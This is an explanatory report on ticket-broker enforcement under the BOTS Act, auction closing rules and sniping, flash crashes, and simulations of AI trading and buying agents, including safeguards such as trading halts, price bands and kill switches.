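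In the policy paper *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, Shearer (2026) argues for restrictions on brokers and contends that fans could still resell tickets to one another without a professional industry. The paper estimates that brokers and ticket platforms' service charges together add $11 billion to US ticket prices each year. Much of that money moves from fans to companies, so the figure doesn't measure wasted spending. Sellers could also shrink the contest for tickets by charging more or holding lotteries, though both have drawbacks.

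### The BOTS Act and its few cases

Congress unanimously passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in December 2016. The Act bans circumventing a technological control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchase limits or posted rules on the order in which people can buy. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to sneakers, restaurant tables or visa appointments.

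For years the government hardly used the law. The FTC brought its first cases under it in January 2021, against three New York brokers. Their penalties came to $31 million, but they paid only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. According to the FTC, Key Investment Group read about those cases that same month and carried on as before.

In March 2025 a presidential order encouraged the FTC to enforce the BOTS Act rigorously (Relix, *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group*). Key Investment Group (2025) expected a lawsuit, and in July it asked a court to declare the FTC's interpretation of the law unconstitutionally vague for resellers who don't use bots. The FTC sued in August. It alleged that over 14 months the company bought 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in 107,265 purchases, for nearly $57 million. The company resold some of them for about $64 million.

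Key Investment Group argued that the case should be dismissed because it used human buyers and the BOTS Act applies only to bots. On April 28, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). The law's operative text refers to "any person" and never uses the word "bot", and a law's nickname can't narrow its text. The judge added that people working together can do the same harm as bots.

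The company also argued that Ticketmaster tolerated what it was doing, and it has some evidence. In February 2024, after learning of the FTC's investigation, the company wrote to Ticketmaster under a false name to confess that it had bought 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert with a limit of six. Customer support replied that purchases made with different accounts and cards were "within the guidelines". The court held that the Act applies however strictly a ticket seller enforces its own rules, and left the question of whether Ticketmaster encouraged the company for a later stage. (In a separate suit, the FTC accuses Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, of cooperating with brokers.)

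At this stage the judge had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the company broke the law. The company's own lawsuit is also going ahead (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case*). In May the FTC asked the judge to reconsider letting that lawsuit proceed (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*). No later ruling in either case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

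Other cases have followed. In July, the FTC announced that Elite Events had accepted a penalty of more than $10.7 million but would have to pay only $300,000 unless it had lied about its finances. In October the government sued REPS, which it says has spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets since 2022. If that is accurate, one broker bought tickets on this scale for years while the Act was in force. Enforcement may deter brokers more now that cases are frequent, but a penalty reduced to what the defendant can pay is a weak threat to a company that has already spent its profits.

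### A fan whose AI agent buys one ticket

The Maryland ruling didn't involve AI agents, but its reasoning applies to them. If the Act isn't limited to bots, using software doesn't by itself make a purchase illegal. A fan who sends an agent to buy one ticket, through the fan's own account and within the purchase limit, does nothing the Act forbids. A ban on agents in the site's terms probably doesn't change this, because the Act protects technological controls, not contract terms.

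The answer could be different if the agent gets past a barrier, such as a puzzle the site uses to keep software out of the queue. The puzzle arguably protects the posted order of purchase, and the ban on circumvention has no exception for someone who buys a single ticket and goes to the concert. The FTC has so far pursued brokers who bought thousands of tickets, and a case against one fan seems very unlikely.

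Ordinary agents may also look suspicious for technical reasons. The FTC says Ticketmaster tries to block multiple purchases for the same event from one IP address. If a company runs thousands of customers' agents from its own data center, their purchases may share a few addresses, and Ticketmaster could block them even though each fan wants only one seat. The company could avoid this by spreading the purchases over many addresses, but that would closely resemble what Key Investment Group allegedly did with its proxy services. Agents may also pay with virtual card numbers, as brokers do.

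Civil penalties require that the defendant knew of the violation, or that the circumstances made it obvious. A fan who typed "get me a ticket for Friday" could reasonably say they didn't know how the agent reached the checkout. The company that built the agent and chose its IP addresses would have a harder time claiming ignorance.

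## Last-second bidding and auction closing rules

A seller who fears setting a price too low can let buyers set it through an auction. This shrinks the resale profit that ticket brokers compete for, but an auction needs a rule for when bidding stops. Under some rules, bidders gain by waiting until the final seconds. Users of auction sites call this "sniping". Traders also use the word for hitting stale quotes, but here it means only last-second bidding.

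### Why timing shouldn't matter

eBay uses proxy bidding. A bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and the site bids for them, raising the price only as far as it must to keep them in the lead. According to *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026), auctions typically last 3, 7 or 10 days, and the bidder with the highest maximum wins and pays the second-highest maximum plus a small amount.

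Suppose a used camera starts at $50 and the price rises in steps of $1. Ana enters a maximum of $100, and Ben enters $120, which is what the camera is worth to him. Ben wins and pays $101, whoever bids first. He would still have paid $101 if he had entered $110, and with a maximum of $90 he would have lost a camera he was willing to buy for $101. With a maximum above $120, he might win at a price higher than the camera is worth to him. It seems each bidder should enter their true value once, at any time. eBay has long advised users to do this, and to do it early.

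The argument assumes that Ana's bid doesn't depend on Ben's. But eBay shows the current price throughout the auction, and bidders can raise their maximum as often as they like.

### One auction under two closing rules

Now suppose Ana is willing to pay $100 but bids only enough to take the lead, and bids again when someone outbids her. Her opening bid of $50 leads all week. Two seconds before the end, Ben bids $120.

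If the end time is fixed, Ana can't respond before the auction closes. The price rises one step above her bid, and Ben gets the camera for $51. If a late bid extends the auction by a minute, Ana sees that she has lost the lead and keeps bidding until she reaches $100. Ben still wins, but he pays $101, so the seller gets $50 more than under the fixed deadline.

A fixed deadline can also give the camera to the bidder who values it less. If Ben values it at only $80, he still wins for $51, although Ana would have paid more. With an extension, Ana wins for $81.

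Late bids sometimes fail to arrive, but Ben can still gain by waiting. If the camera is worth $120 to him, bidding early earns him $19 because Ana has time to push the price to $101, while a successful last-second bid earns him $69. Waiting therefore earns him more on average as long as his bid has at least a 28% chance of getting through.

Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, give two further reasons to bid late. A dishonest seller may use a second account to bid up the price, and a late bid leaves no time for that. Experts also bid late to hide their interest, because when a well-known dealer bids on an antique, others conclude that it is genuine and join in. One antiques bidder told the researchers that a well-known expert who bids early has "authenticated the item for free".

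Bidders may also wait in order to cooperate tacitly against the seller. Suppose Ana and Ben each value the camera at $100. If both bid early, they drive the price to $100 and neither gains anything. If both wait, and each late bid has a one-in-five chance of failing, each bidder has a 16% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives and paying $50. Waiting is therefore worth $8 on average to each of them, while the seller's average revenue falls from $100 to $80. Neither wants to bid early, because the other would respond and start a bidding war.

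Economists disagree about how plausible this last explanation is. Dimitri (2022) challenges it in *Last minute only bidding is implausible in eBay sealed bid type-of-auctions*, using a simple model with two bidders and two periods.

### eBay and Amazon compared

Around 2000, Amazon also ran auctions, with rules much like eBay's except for the ending. eBay auctions stopped at a fixed time, while Amazon auctions continued past their scheduled end until ten minutes had gone by without a bid.

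Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 eBay auctions with 240 Amazon auctions, all completed between October 1999 and January 2000. Half were for computers and half for antiques. The eBay auctions had 1,344 bidders and the Amazon auctions had 935. For Amazon, they measured the time from each bid to the deadline in force when the bid arrived.

| | eBay, fixed end | Amazon, extended after late bids |
|---|---|---|
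| Bidders who made their last bid in the final hour | 20% | 7% |
| Computer auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| Auctions with a bid in the last minute | 89 of 240 | 1 of 240 |
| Auctions with a bid in the last ten seconds | 29 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The difference in late bidding between antiques and computers on eBay fits the idea that experts bid late to hide what they know, since a computer's value is easier to look up than an antique's. Bidders with more past transactions bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon, which is hard to explain as mere procrastination.

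The researchers also sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction. Only a fifth replied, but 91% of those said they usually planned to bid late, most of them to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. The typical respondent estimated that about one planned late bid in ten reached eBay after the close, and that something else kept them from bidding as planned another tenth of the time. Bots failed less often. eSnipe, a service that bids for its customers seconds before the end, reported that 4.5% of its bids failed to get through in September 2000.

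Because eBay was much larger and people chose which site to use, differences between the users could explain part of the gap in the table.

### Testing the closing rule in a laboratory

Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, removed that problem by randomly assigning people to closing rules. In each auction, two participants bid on an imaginary item. Each had a private value for it between $6 and $10, and the winner received their own value minus the price, in cash. Everyone played a series of auctions against changing opponents.

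The auctions had an early stage, with time to respond to every bid, and a late stage with one last chance to bid. Two versions had a fixed end. Late bids always arrived in one of them, while one in five failed to arrive in the other. A third version also had the one-in-five failure rate, but a late bid that arrived reopened the early stage, as on Amazon.

In all three versions, about 40% of participants bid late at first. By the eighteenth auction, the share had fallen to about 10% under the extension rule. With a fixed end time, it had risen to 50% when late bids could fail and to 80% when they were certain to go through. The closing rule alone was enough to produce the difference in late bidding between eBay and Amazon.

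The two fixed-end versions also help separate the motives. Tacit cooperation works only if some bids get lost, so it predicts more waiting when late bids are risky. Participants instead waited more when late bids were safe, which suggests they were mainly taking advantage of rivals who raised their bids step by step. The National Bank of Belgium's *Some evidence on late bidding in eBay auctions* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion from real auctions. It finds no sign of gains from cooperation and describes late bidding as a response to people who bid repeatedly. It also finds that experts tend to bid last. But bidders in its data moved slightly earlier as they learned eBay's rules, contrary to what Roth and Ockenfels found.

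Late bidding also made the visible price less informative. Among experienced participants, the price at the end of the early stage was more than 90% of the final price under the extension rule, but less than 50% under a fixed deadline when late bids were certain to go through. An AI agent that checks the current price to decide whether to enter an auction would learn much less from it under the fixed deadline.

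### How much waiting gains

The $50 saving in the camera example is far larger than what bidders usually gain from bidding late. Gray and Reiley bid on 70 pairs of items on eBay, such as video games and toy cars. They entered the same maximum bid for both items in a pair, one several days before the auction ended and the other ten seconds before. Prices were 2.54% lower with the late bid, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, Ely and Hossain (2006) ran a similar experiment with newly released DVDs and found a real but small gain. These were common goods with well-known prices, so the results are only weak evidence about antiques.

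### What happens when every bidder has an agent

Waiting for an auction to end takes time and attention, which keeps many people from doing it. An AI agent can wait for a thousand auctions to end without forgetting any. The laboratory auction in which late bids were safe is probably the best guide to a market of such agents, and four in five participants there ended up bidding late.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to play the bidders in a simulated eBay-style marketplace. The winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end and 2 of 30 with an extension rule. The sample is small and the model is old, but the closing rule had the same effect as it did on people.

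A fixed deadline then favors the agent that can bid latest and still get its bid in. Ben beats Ana by bidding two seconds before the end because she can't respond that quickly. If her agent can respond in one second, his agent has to wait until the final second, and if hers gets faster, his has to bid even later. Bids also pile up in the same instant, when the site is most likely to lose some of them.

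This race should cost much less than the one on stock exchanges, because the highest maximum bid wins and timing only breaks ties. The gain from waiting also depends on rivals who raise their bids step by step, which better agents may not do. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in sealed-bid auctions, where nobody sees the other bids. The model's bids differed from its true values by only 0.2% on average when the winner paid the second-highest bid. If Ana's agent likewise enters her full $100 at the start, Ben pays $101 no matter when he bids.

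But Ben's agent can't know in advance what kind of rival it faces. As long as waiting itself has no downside and late bids rarely fail, it loses almost nothing by waiting. Under a fixed deadline, then, most agents will probably bid at the last moment, for a small average gain, and people bidding by hand in small steps will probably lose most often.

Sealed bids also remove the reason to wait. An agent can submit its maximum on the first day without revealing it to rivals, because the operator opens all the bids together after the deadline, much as a batch auction collects orders and clears them together. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, however, sealed bids produced the lowest revenue and most often gave the item to someone other than the bidder who valued it most. Inexperienced participants bid too little and found out only after the auction had ended. Agents that bid as accurately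 as GPT-5-mini would largely avoid this problem, but GPT-4o would not, since its sealed bids were off by 8.7% and mostly too low.

### The drawbacks of extensions

eBay is now moving toward extensions, although it restricts what AI agents may do on its site. It began testing them on trading cards in 2025 and later added vehicles. On August 17, 2026, it was due to apply them to every auction in Australia, according to Drecksler (2026), in *eBay applies Extended Bidding to every auction in Australia on August 17*. A bid in the last minute resets the clock to 60 seconds, and the auction ends when a full minute passes without one. eBay says its pilot brought stronger bidding and, for many sought-after items, higher prices. That is the company's own account of its own test, but it is what the camera example predicts.

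Some buyers object to extended bidding. One, a professional buyer of collectibles with 125 to 225 last-second bids pending at any time, wrote in a comment on Steiner (2026), *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?*, that extensions would probably destroy their ability to buy on eBay. Such a buyer can still enter a maximum and leave, but will pay more whenever a rival uses the extra time to respond. A dishonest seller can also use the extra time to bid from a second account.

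When late bids extend an auction, experts can no longer hide what they know by bidding at the last second, and they may stop bidding. Roth and Ockenfels therefore do not recommend one closing rule for all sellers. Extensions should raise the price of a laptop, but an antiques auction might do better with a fixed end if that attracts dealers who can recognize a valuable piece.

Extensions can also make an auction last a long time. If two agents raise the price of the camera from $50 to $100 in steps of $1, and each waits almost the full minute before bidding, the auction lasts another 50 minutes. People would get impatient and give up or make a bigger bid, but agents don't get impatient. The operator can shorten the auction by requiring larger steps. If it limits the number of extensions instead, the end of the last one becomes a fixed deadline, and agents again race to bid just before it.

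An extension removes the advantage of bidding late only if it is long enough for the slowest serious bidder to respond. Sotheby's adds two minutes to its online auctions after a bid in the final minute, according to Sports Illustrated's *What collectors should know as eBay pilots extended bidding*. Value Added Resource's *eBay Tests Extended Bidding For Trading Card Auctions* reports that sellers on eBay Live, the company's live-video auctions, can choose an extension of only five seconds. That may be enough time for a person watching the video but not for a slower AI agent.

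The rule also doesn't stop bots from bidding late by default. The cllct article *eBay's extended bidding test draws mixed reviews from card buyers, sellers, snipers* reports that eSnipe has already changed its software to bid within each extension. Each of those bids gives every rival another minute to respond.

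## Flash crashes and the safeguards against them

Exchanges sometimes halt trading when prices move too fast for buyers to appear, much as an auction site extends its deadline to give slow bidders time to respond. The best-known example of such a rapid move is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down about 9% on the day, and it regained most of the sudden loss within minutes.

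### May 6, 2010

The two US agencies that oversee these markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that year, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017). It centers on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was then worth about $50,000. The agencies describe this sequence, in Eastern time:

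1. At 2:32 p.m., on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency firms and other traders bought the contracts at first. Some of the buyers sold matching shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.
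3. The fast firms then stopped adding to their holdings and passed contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. Other buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
5. The exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
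6. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because of small investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to where it had started.

The mutual fund's order was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, but volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast firms double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyer has arrived.

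The safeguard paused trading if carrying out stop orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and a single auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

### Whether fast traders caused the fall

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, using data that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about a third of trading volume on the three days before the crash.

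The researchers found no significant change in how these accounts traded in response to prices while the market fell, but slower market makers did change their behavior. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The firms that normally absorb such imbalances had far too little capacity, and other traders bought most of the excess.

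This is good evidence that fast firms didn't start the fall, but they probably made it worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price dropped sharply. Even on the ordinary days, they tended to sell just before the price fell. They made 55% of the last immediate sales before the best buying price dropped, compared with 34% of all immediate sales. This is consistent with the races for stale quotes that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London. A program can therefore contribute to a crash while doing what it does every day, so a test on calm days may not reveal the danger.

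The data have an important gap. They show trades but not canceled orders, so they can't show which firms withdrew their offers to buy.

*High-Frequency Trading: The Faster, the Better?* (Savani, 2012) reports a rival explanation from Nanex, a market data company, which blamed fast firms' own sales for triggering the crash. Nanex also argued that the mutual fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later research that found half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. This weakens Nanex's case but doesn't settle how much the fast firms added to the fall.

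### Knight Capital's faulty program

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old switch, which on the eighth server still activated a program Knight had abandoned years earlier. That program did not register when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

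Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers.

The program moved some share prices sharply, but it didn't force anyone else to trade. The damage ended when Knight stopped the program, and Knight bore most of it.

### The forced sales of October 2025

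On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that Bitcoin dropped more than 14%, from a high that day of about $122,600 to $104,800. On the exchange Binance, a smaller token called ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent. Exchanges liquidated, or forcibly closed, about $19 billion of traders' positions. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's blog post, reports that at least 1.6 million accounts were liquidated and that the main cause is still disputed.

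Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no end date, and deposit only a fraction of the bet's value. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange forces a sale a little earlier, perhaps after a 9% fall. That sale pushes the price down further, and the exchange then has to close the position of another trader who could have survived a 9% fall but not a 10% one.

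The sales also spread from one coin to another. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that many traders used one pool of collateral for all their positions. A collapse in a small token could therefore force the sale of a trader's Bitcoin. Frozen exchange websites kept some traders from moving money in time to prevent this.

If an exchange can't sell fast enough to cover the losses, its last resort is auto-deleveraging, which means closing winning traders' positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds that one exchange, Hyperliquid, closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), Hyperliquid had a shortfall of $304.5 million but took $704.6 million from winning traders. Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent, but a trader who had balanced a losing bet with a winning one may be left with only the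 losing one.

### How feedback multiplies a fall

Suppose each 1% fall forces sales that push the price down by a further *k*%. Those sales force others, which push it down by *k* × *k*%, and so on. The total fall, in percent, is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

An initial fall of 1% grows to 2% if *k* is 0.5, 10% if *k* is 0.9, and 20% if *k* is 0.95. If *k* is 1, each round of sales lowers the price as much as the last, and the fall continues until trading stops or new buyers arrive.

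The value of *k* depends on how much people have to sell after a 1% fall and how far those sales move the price. Suppose a 1% fall forces $50 million of sales, and it takes $100 million of sales to move the price by 1%. Then *k* is 0.5. If half the buyers leave, $50 million is enough to move the price by 1%, and *k* rises to 1 even though the sellers haven't changed. This is why it was dangerous when buyers disappeared in 2010. In Knight's case, *k* was probably close to zero.

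Hyperliquid's public records for October 2025 link each forced sale to a trader. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) uses them to study the crash and describes the process as "subcritical", meaning that each forced sale led to fewer than one more on average (*k* < 1 in the formula). Single tokens may still have been much less stable than the average. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out that similar measurements aren't possible for Binance because it no longer publishes intraday liquidation data.

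### What AI agents could add

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a flash crash caused by AI agents. Regulators are worried about one, however, and the Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. The best evidence on the size of the risk comes from a simulation by Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

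Researchers gave each of three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) 300 shares and asked what it would do in 108 market situations. They then filled a simulated market with agents that bought and sold as often as the models had chosen to. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, which is about how long a popular open-source trading agent takes to make one. The market also had ordinary investors who bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value.

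Without AI agents, a large outside sell-off like the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2%. DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, and 400 agents that followed its choices deepened the drop to 17.3%. By the formula, that makes *k* about 0.47, because 9.2 / (1 − 0.47) is roughly 17.3. The conversion is only approximate, since an agent can't sell more than it holds, but it makes the different simulations easier to compare:

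| AI agents in the market | Deepest fall | Approximate *k* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0 |
| 400 Luna | 9.2% | 0 |
| 400 Gemini | 10.8% | 0.15 |
| 400, split among the three models | 12.8% | 0.28 |
| 400 DeepSeek, deciding at different intervals | 13.3% | 0.31 |
| 400 DeepSeek, with five investor personalities | 14.1% | 0.35 |
| 400 DeepSeek | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 DeepSeek | 23.7% | 0.61 |
| 400 DeepSeek, deciding every minute | 35.9% | 0.74 |

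Sharing a model is dangerous if that model sells when prices fall. The mixed market did better than the all-DeepSeek one because a third of its agents followed Luna, which never traded on price changes alone. Mixing three models that all sell when prices fall might help very little. Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

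Varied instructions helped DeepSeek agents but hurt Luna agents. One of the five personalities was a momentum trader, which sells when prices fall. Adding it deepened the price drop among 400 Luna agents from 9.2% to 12.7%. An operator who wants variety therefore needs to check how the new agents trade when prices fall.

Shared data can start a crash even when *k* is zero. When Wang and Saxena added a fake headline about an accounting investigation, all three models usually sold everything they held. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs. If the headline reached only half of them, the price never fell that far, but with 400 agents it always did. Luna agents crashed the market in much the same way, because they were all reacting to the headline rather than to one another's sales.

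Faster agents made the sell-off worse because they sold again before ordinary investors had absorbed the earlier sales. This problem differs from a speed race because an agent could do harm without acting before the others.

The simulated market was small. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded stock. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents to cause a headline crash. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agent-run accounts by September 2026, but only those holding the same share and reacting in the same way would add to a crash. For now, small stocks are more exposed to such crashes than the market as a whole.

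### Trading halts and price bands

A halt gives buyers time to notice a low price and return. In 2010, the E-mini steadied as soon as trading resumed, but one case can't prove that the halt caused the recovery. The CME still uses automatic halts. According to Interactive Brokers, they stopped trading in stock index futures several times on April 9, 2025, after news of a pause in US tariffs.

US exchanges also use price bands. In the version that Wang and Saxena simulated, a share can't trade more than 5% away from its average price over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. These bands reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%. But they didn't cause any pauses in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the band moved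 down with it.

A halt can also cause some of the selling it is supposed to prevent, because traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, prices reached the first limit in about 13 minutes and the second within a few minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

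Bad economic news may explain part of that rush, and evidence from other markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied shares in Taiwan, which had a daily limit on price changes. They found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but only weak evidence that prices fell faster near the lower one.

AI agents could make such a rush worse, because they can constantly monitor the distance to a limit and act on it immediately. Wang and Saxena's simulation can't test this, since the models weren't told about any halt. Short halts should be safer, because a trader has much less reason to fear being unable to sell for five seconds than being locked in until the next day.

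### Pre-trade checks and kill switches

Some safeguards apply to one trader at a time. A pre-trade check compares each order with a preset limit before it reaches the exchange, and a kill switch cancels all of a trader's open orders. US rules require brokers to block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

The US rule was already in force when Knight's program went wrong. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the SEC found that no automatic control enforced it. An automatically enforced limit would probably have prevented most of the $460 million loss.

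These checks are much less effective against a crash made up of many small orders. Each simulated agent held about $30,000 of shares, and a sale of that size would look normal to a broker. Wang and Saxena therefore tested a loss limit, under which an agent that had lost 3% had to stop trading but kept its shares. With this limit, 400 agents no longer deepened the outside sell-off.

A stop-loss order with the same 3% threshold had the opposite effect because it sold the shares. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half. A stop-loss may protect one investor, but when everyone has one, each wave of sales can push more agents past their thresholds. The same thing happens when a crypto exchange liquidates its customers' positions.

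The loss limit was less effective against the fake headline, since the agents sold before they had lost anything. A second rule worked better: it blocked all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for a language model to decide. With 400 agents, this reduced the headline crash from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The rule also stopped the agents unnecessarily at times. In a calm hour, it stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser threshold caused fewer false alarms and still prevented most of the damage.

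In the simulation, investors did better with these order-blocking controls even when the bad news was true and the controls could trap them in a share that had lost value. They did better because unrestricted agents pushed the price well below the share's new value and sold near the bottom.

That result depends on the ordinary investors always being ready to buy. If AI agents did most of the buying in a real market, blocking their orders would remove buyers as well as sellers. An operator would then do better to pause the whole market and reopen it with an auction, as the CME did in 2010.

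Developers have paid little attention to these controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none with a way to halt trading that bypasses the language model. None of the seven with published code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

### What a halt could mean in a shop

Shops are less prone to this kind of crash than exchanges, because a fall in the price of televisions doesn't force anyone to sell one. Feedback can still arise when programs set prices based on each other's prices. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price slightly below the other's, while the second seller's program set its price 27% above the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy cost more than $23 million. A person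 wouldn't have paid that, but an AI agent told to get the book at any price might have.

Buying agents could also create a shortage. Suppose many factories use agents that order parts early when a supplier's stock runs low. If each 1% drop in stock leads the agents to order another 0.5%, an initial drop of 1% becomes 2%, by the same formula as before. If the agents react more strongly as stock falls, the supplier could sell out even though the factories need no more parts than usual.

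To halt this market, the supplier could keep accepting requests but stop confirming them for an hour. It could then compare the total with normal demand, ask about unusually large orders and divide the stock. To prevent runaway prices, a shop could require a person to approve any large change. Shops can also often cancel an order before it ships, which is less disruptive than reversing a trade on an exchange.

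Payment limits are a weaker substitute. Wang and Saxena note that card payments already go through spending limits and fraud checks that an agent can't bypass through persuasion. These protect individual customers from large losses, but a thousand agents can each stay within their limits and together buy all the stock in a warehouse.

A halt at one supplier may also move the problem elsewhere. The five-second pause in 2010 applied only to the E-mini, and some individual shares had their worst falls after it ended. If a supplier stops confirming orders, agents will probably turn to its competitors within seconds and cause a shortage there. Some buyers, such as a hospital that needs a replacement part today, can't wait for the halt to end. The supplier would have to make an exception for urgent orders and ask for proof, because otherwise every agent would claim its order was urgent.

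## How AI agents behave in markets so far

Researchers have begun testing AI agents as buyers and sellers, mostly in simulations and at least once with real goods. The results partly support the comparison with bots. AI agents respond to a market's rules, and some favor whoever comes first almost as strongly as a stock exchange does. But they react far more slowly than bots, and the wording of an offer can change what they buy, though it doesn't affect a checkout bot.

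### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describe a simulated market where language models do the buying and the selling. In the larger version, 100 buyer agents order meals for customers, and 300 seller agents represent Mexican restaurants. The researchers also ran tests with contractors in place of restaurants.

A buyer agent might have to find crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. At the start, it has no information about which restaurants have live music or what they charge, and the restaurants have none about what the customer wants. The buyer agent searches a directory and messages some of the restaurants. Their agents answer questions and send proposals that list dishes and prices, and the buyer agent accepts a proposal by paying.

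The researchers invented all the customers and restaurants, so they could work out the best purchase for each customer. They scored every purchase with a formula:

score = value of a suitable meal × fit − price paid

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal is worth $40, and an agent that pays $18 for one scores 22. If the customer requires live music, an agent that pays $15 at a restaurant without it scores −15. Consumer welfare is the sum of all the scores. Most people would still get some value from a meal without live music, so this formula probably overstates the harm from mistakes.

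In the test with good search, each agent received the three restaurants that best matched its request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. They did better than a rule that picked at random among restaurants meeting every requirement, so they found low prices as well as suitable meals.

With poor search, agents had to write their own queries and page through lists of ten restaurants, and the search matched only on menus. Welfare fell, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule that always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. That rule didn't account for live music or parking, which the agents could ask about. Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, did badly with either kind of search, sometimes stopping before it paid and sometimes buying far too much.

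Longer lists of search results lowered welfare. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 (from 1,800 to 600 units, according to Microsoft's summary of the project). The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its figure is a poor measure of what that model could do.

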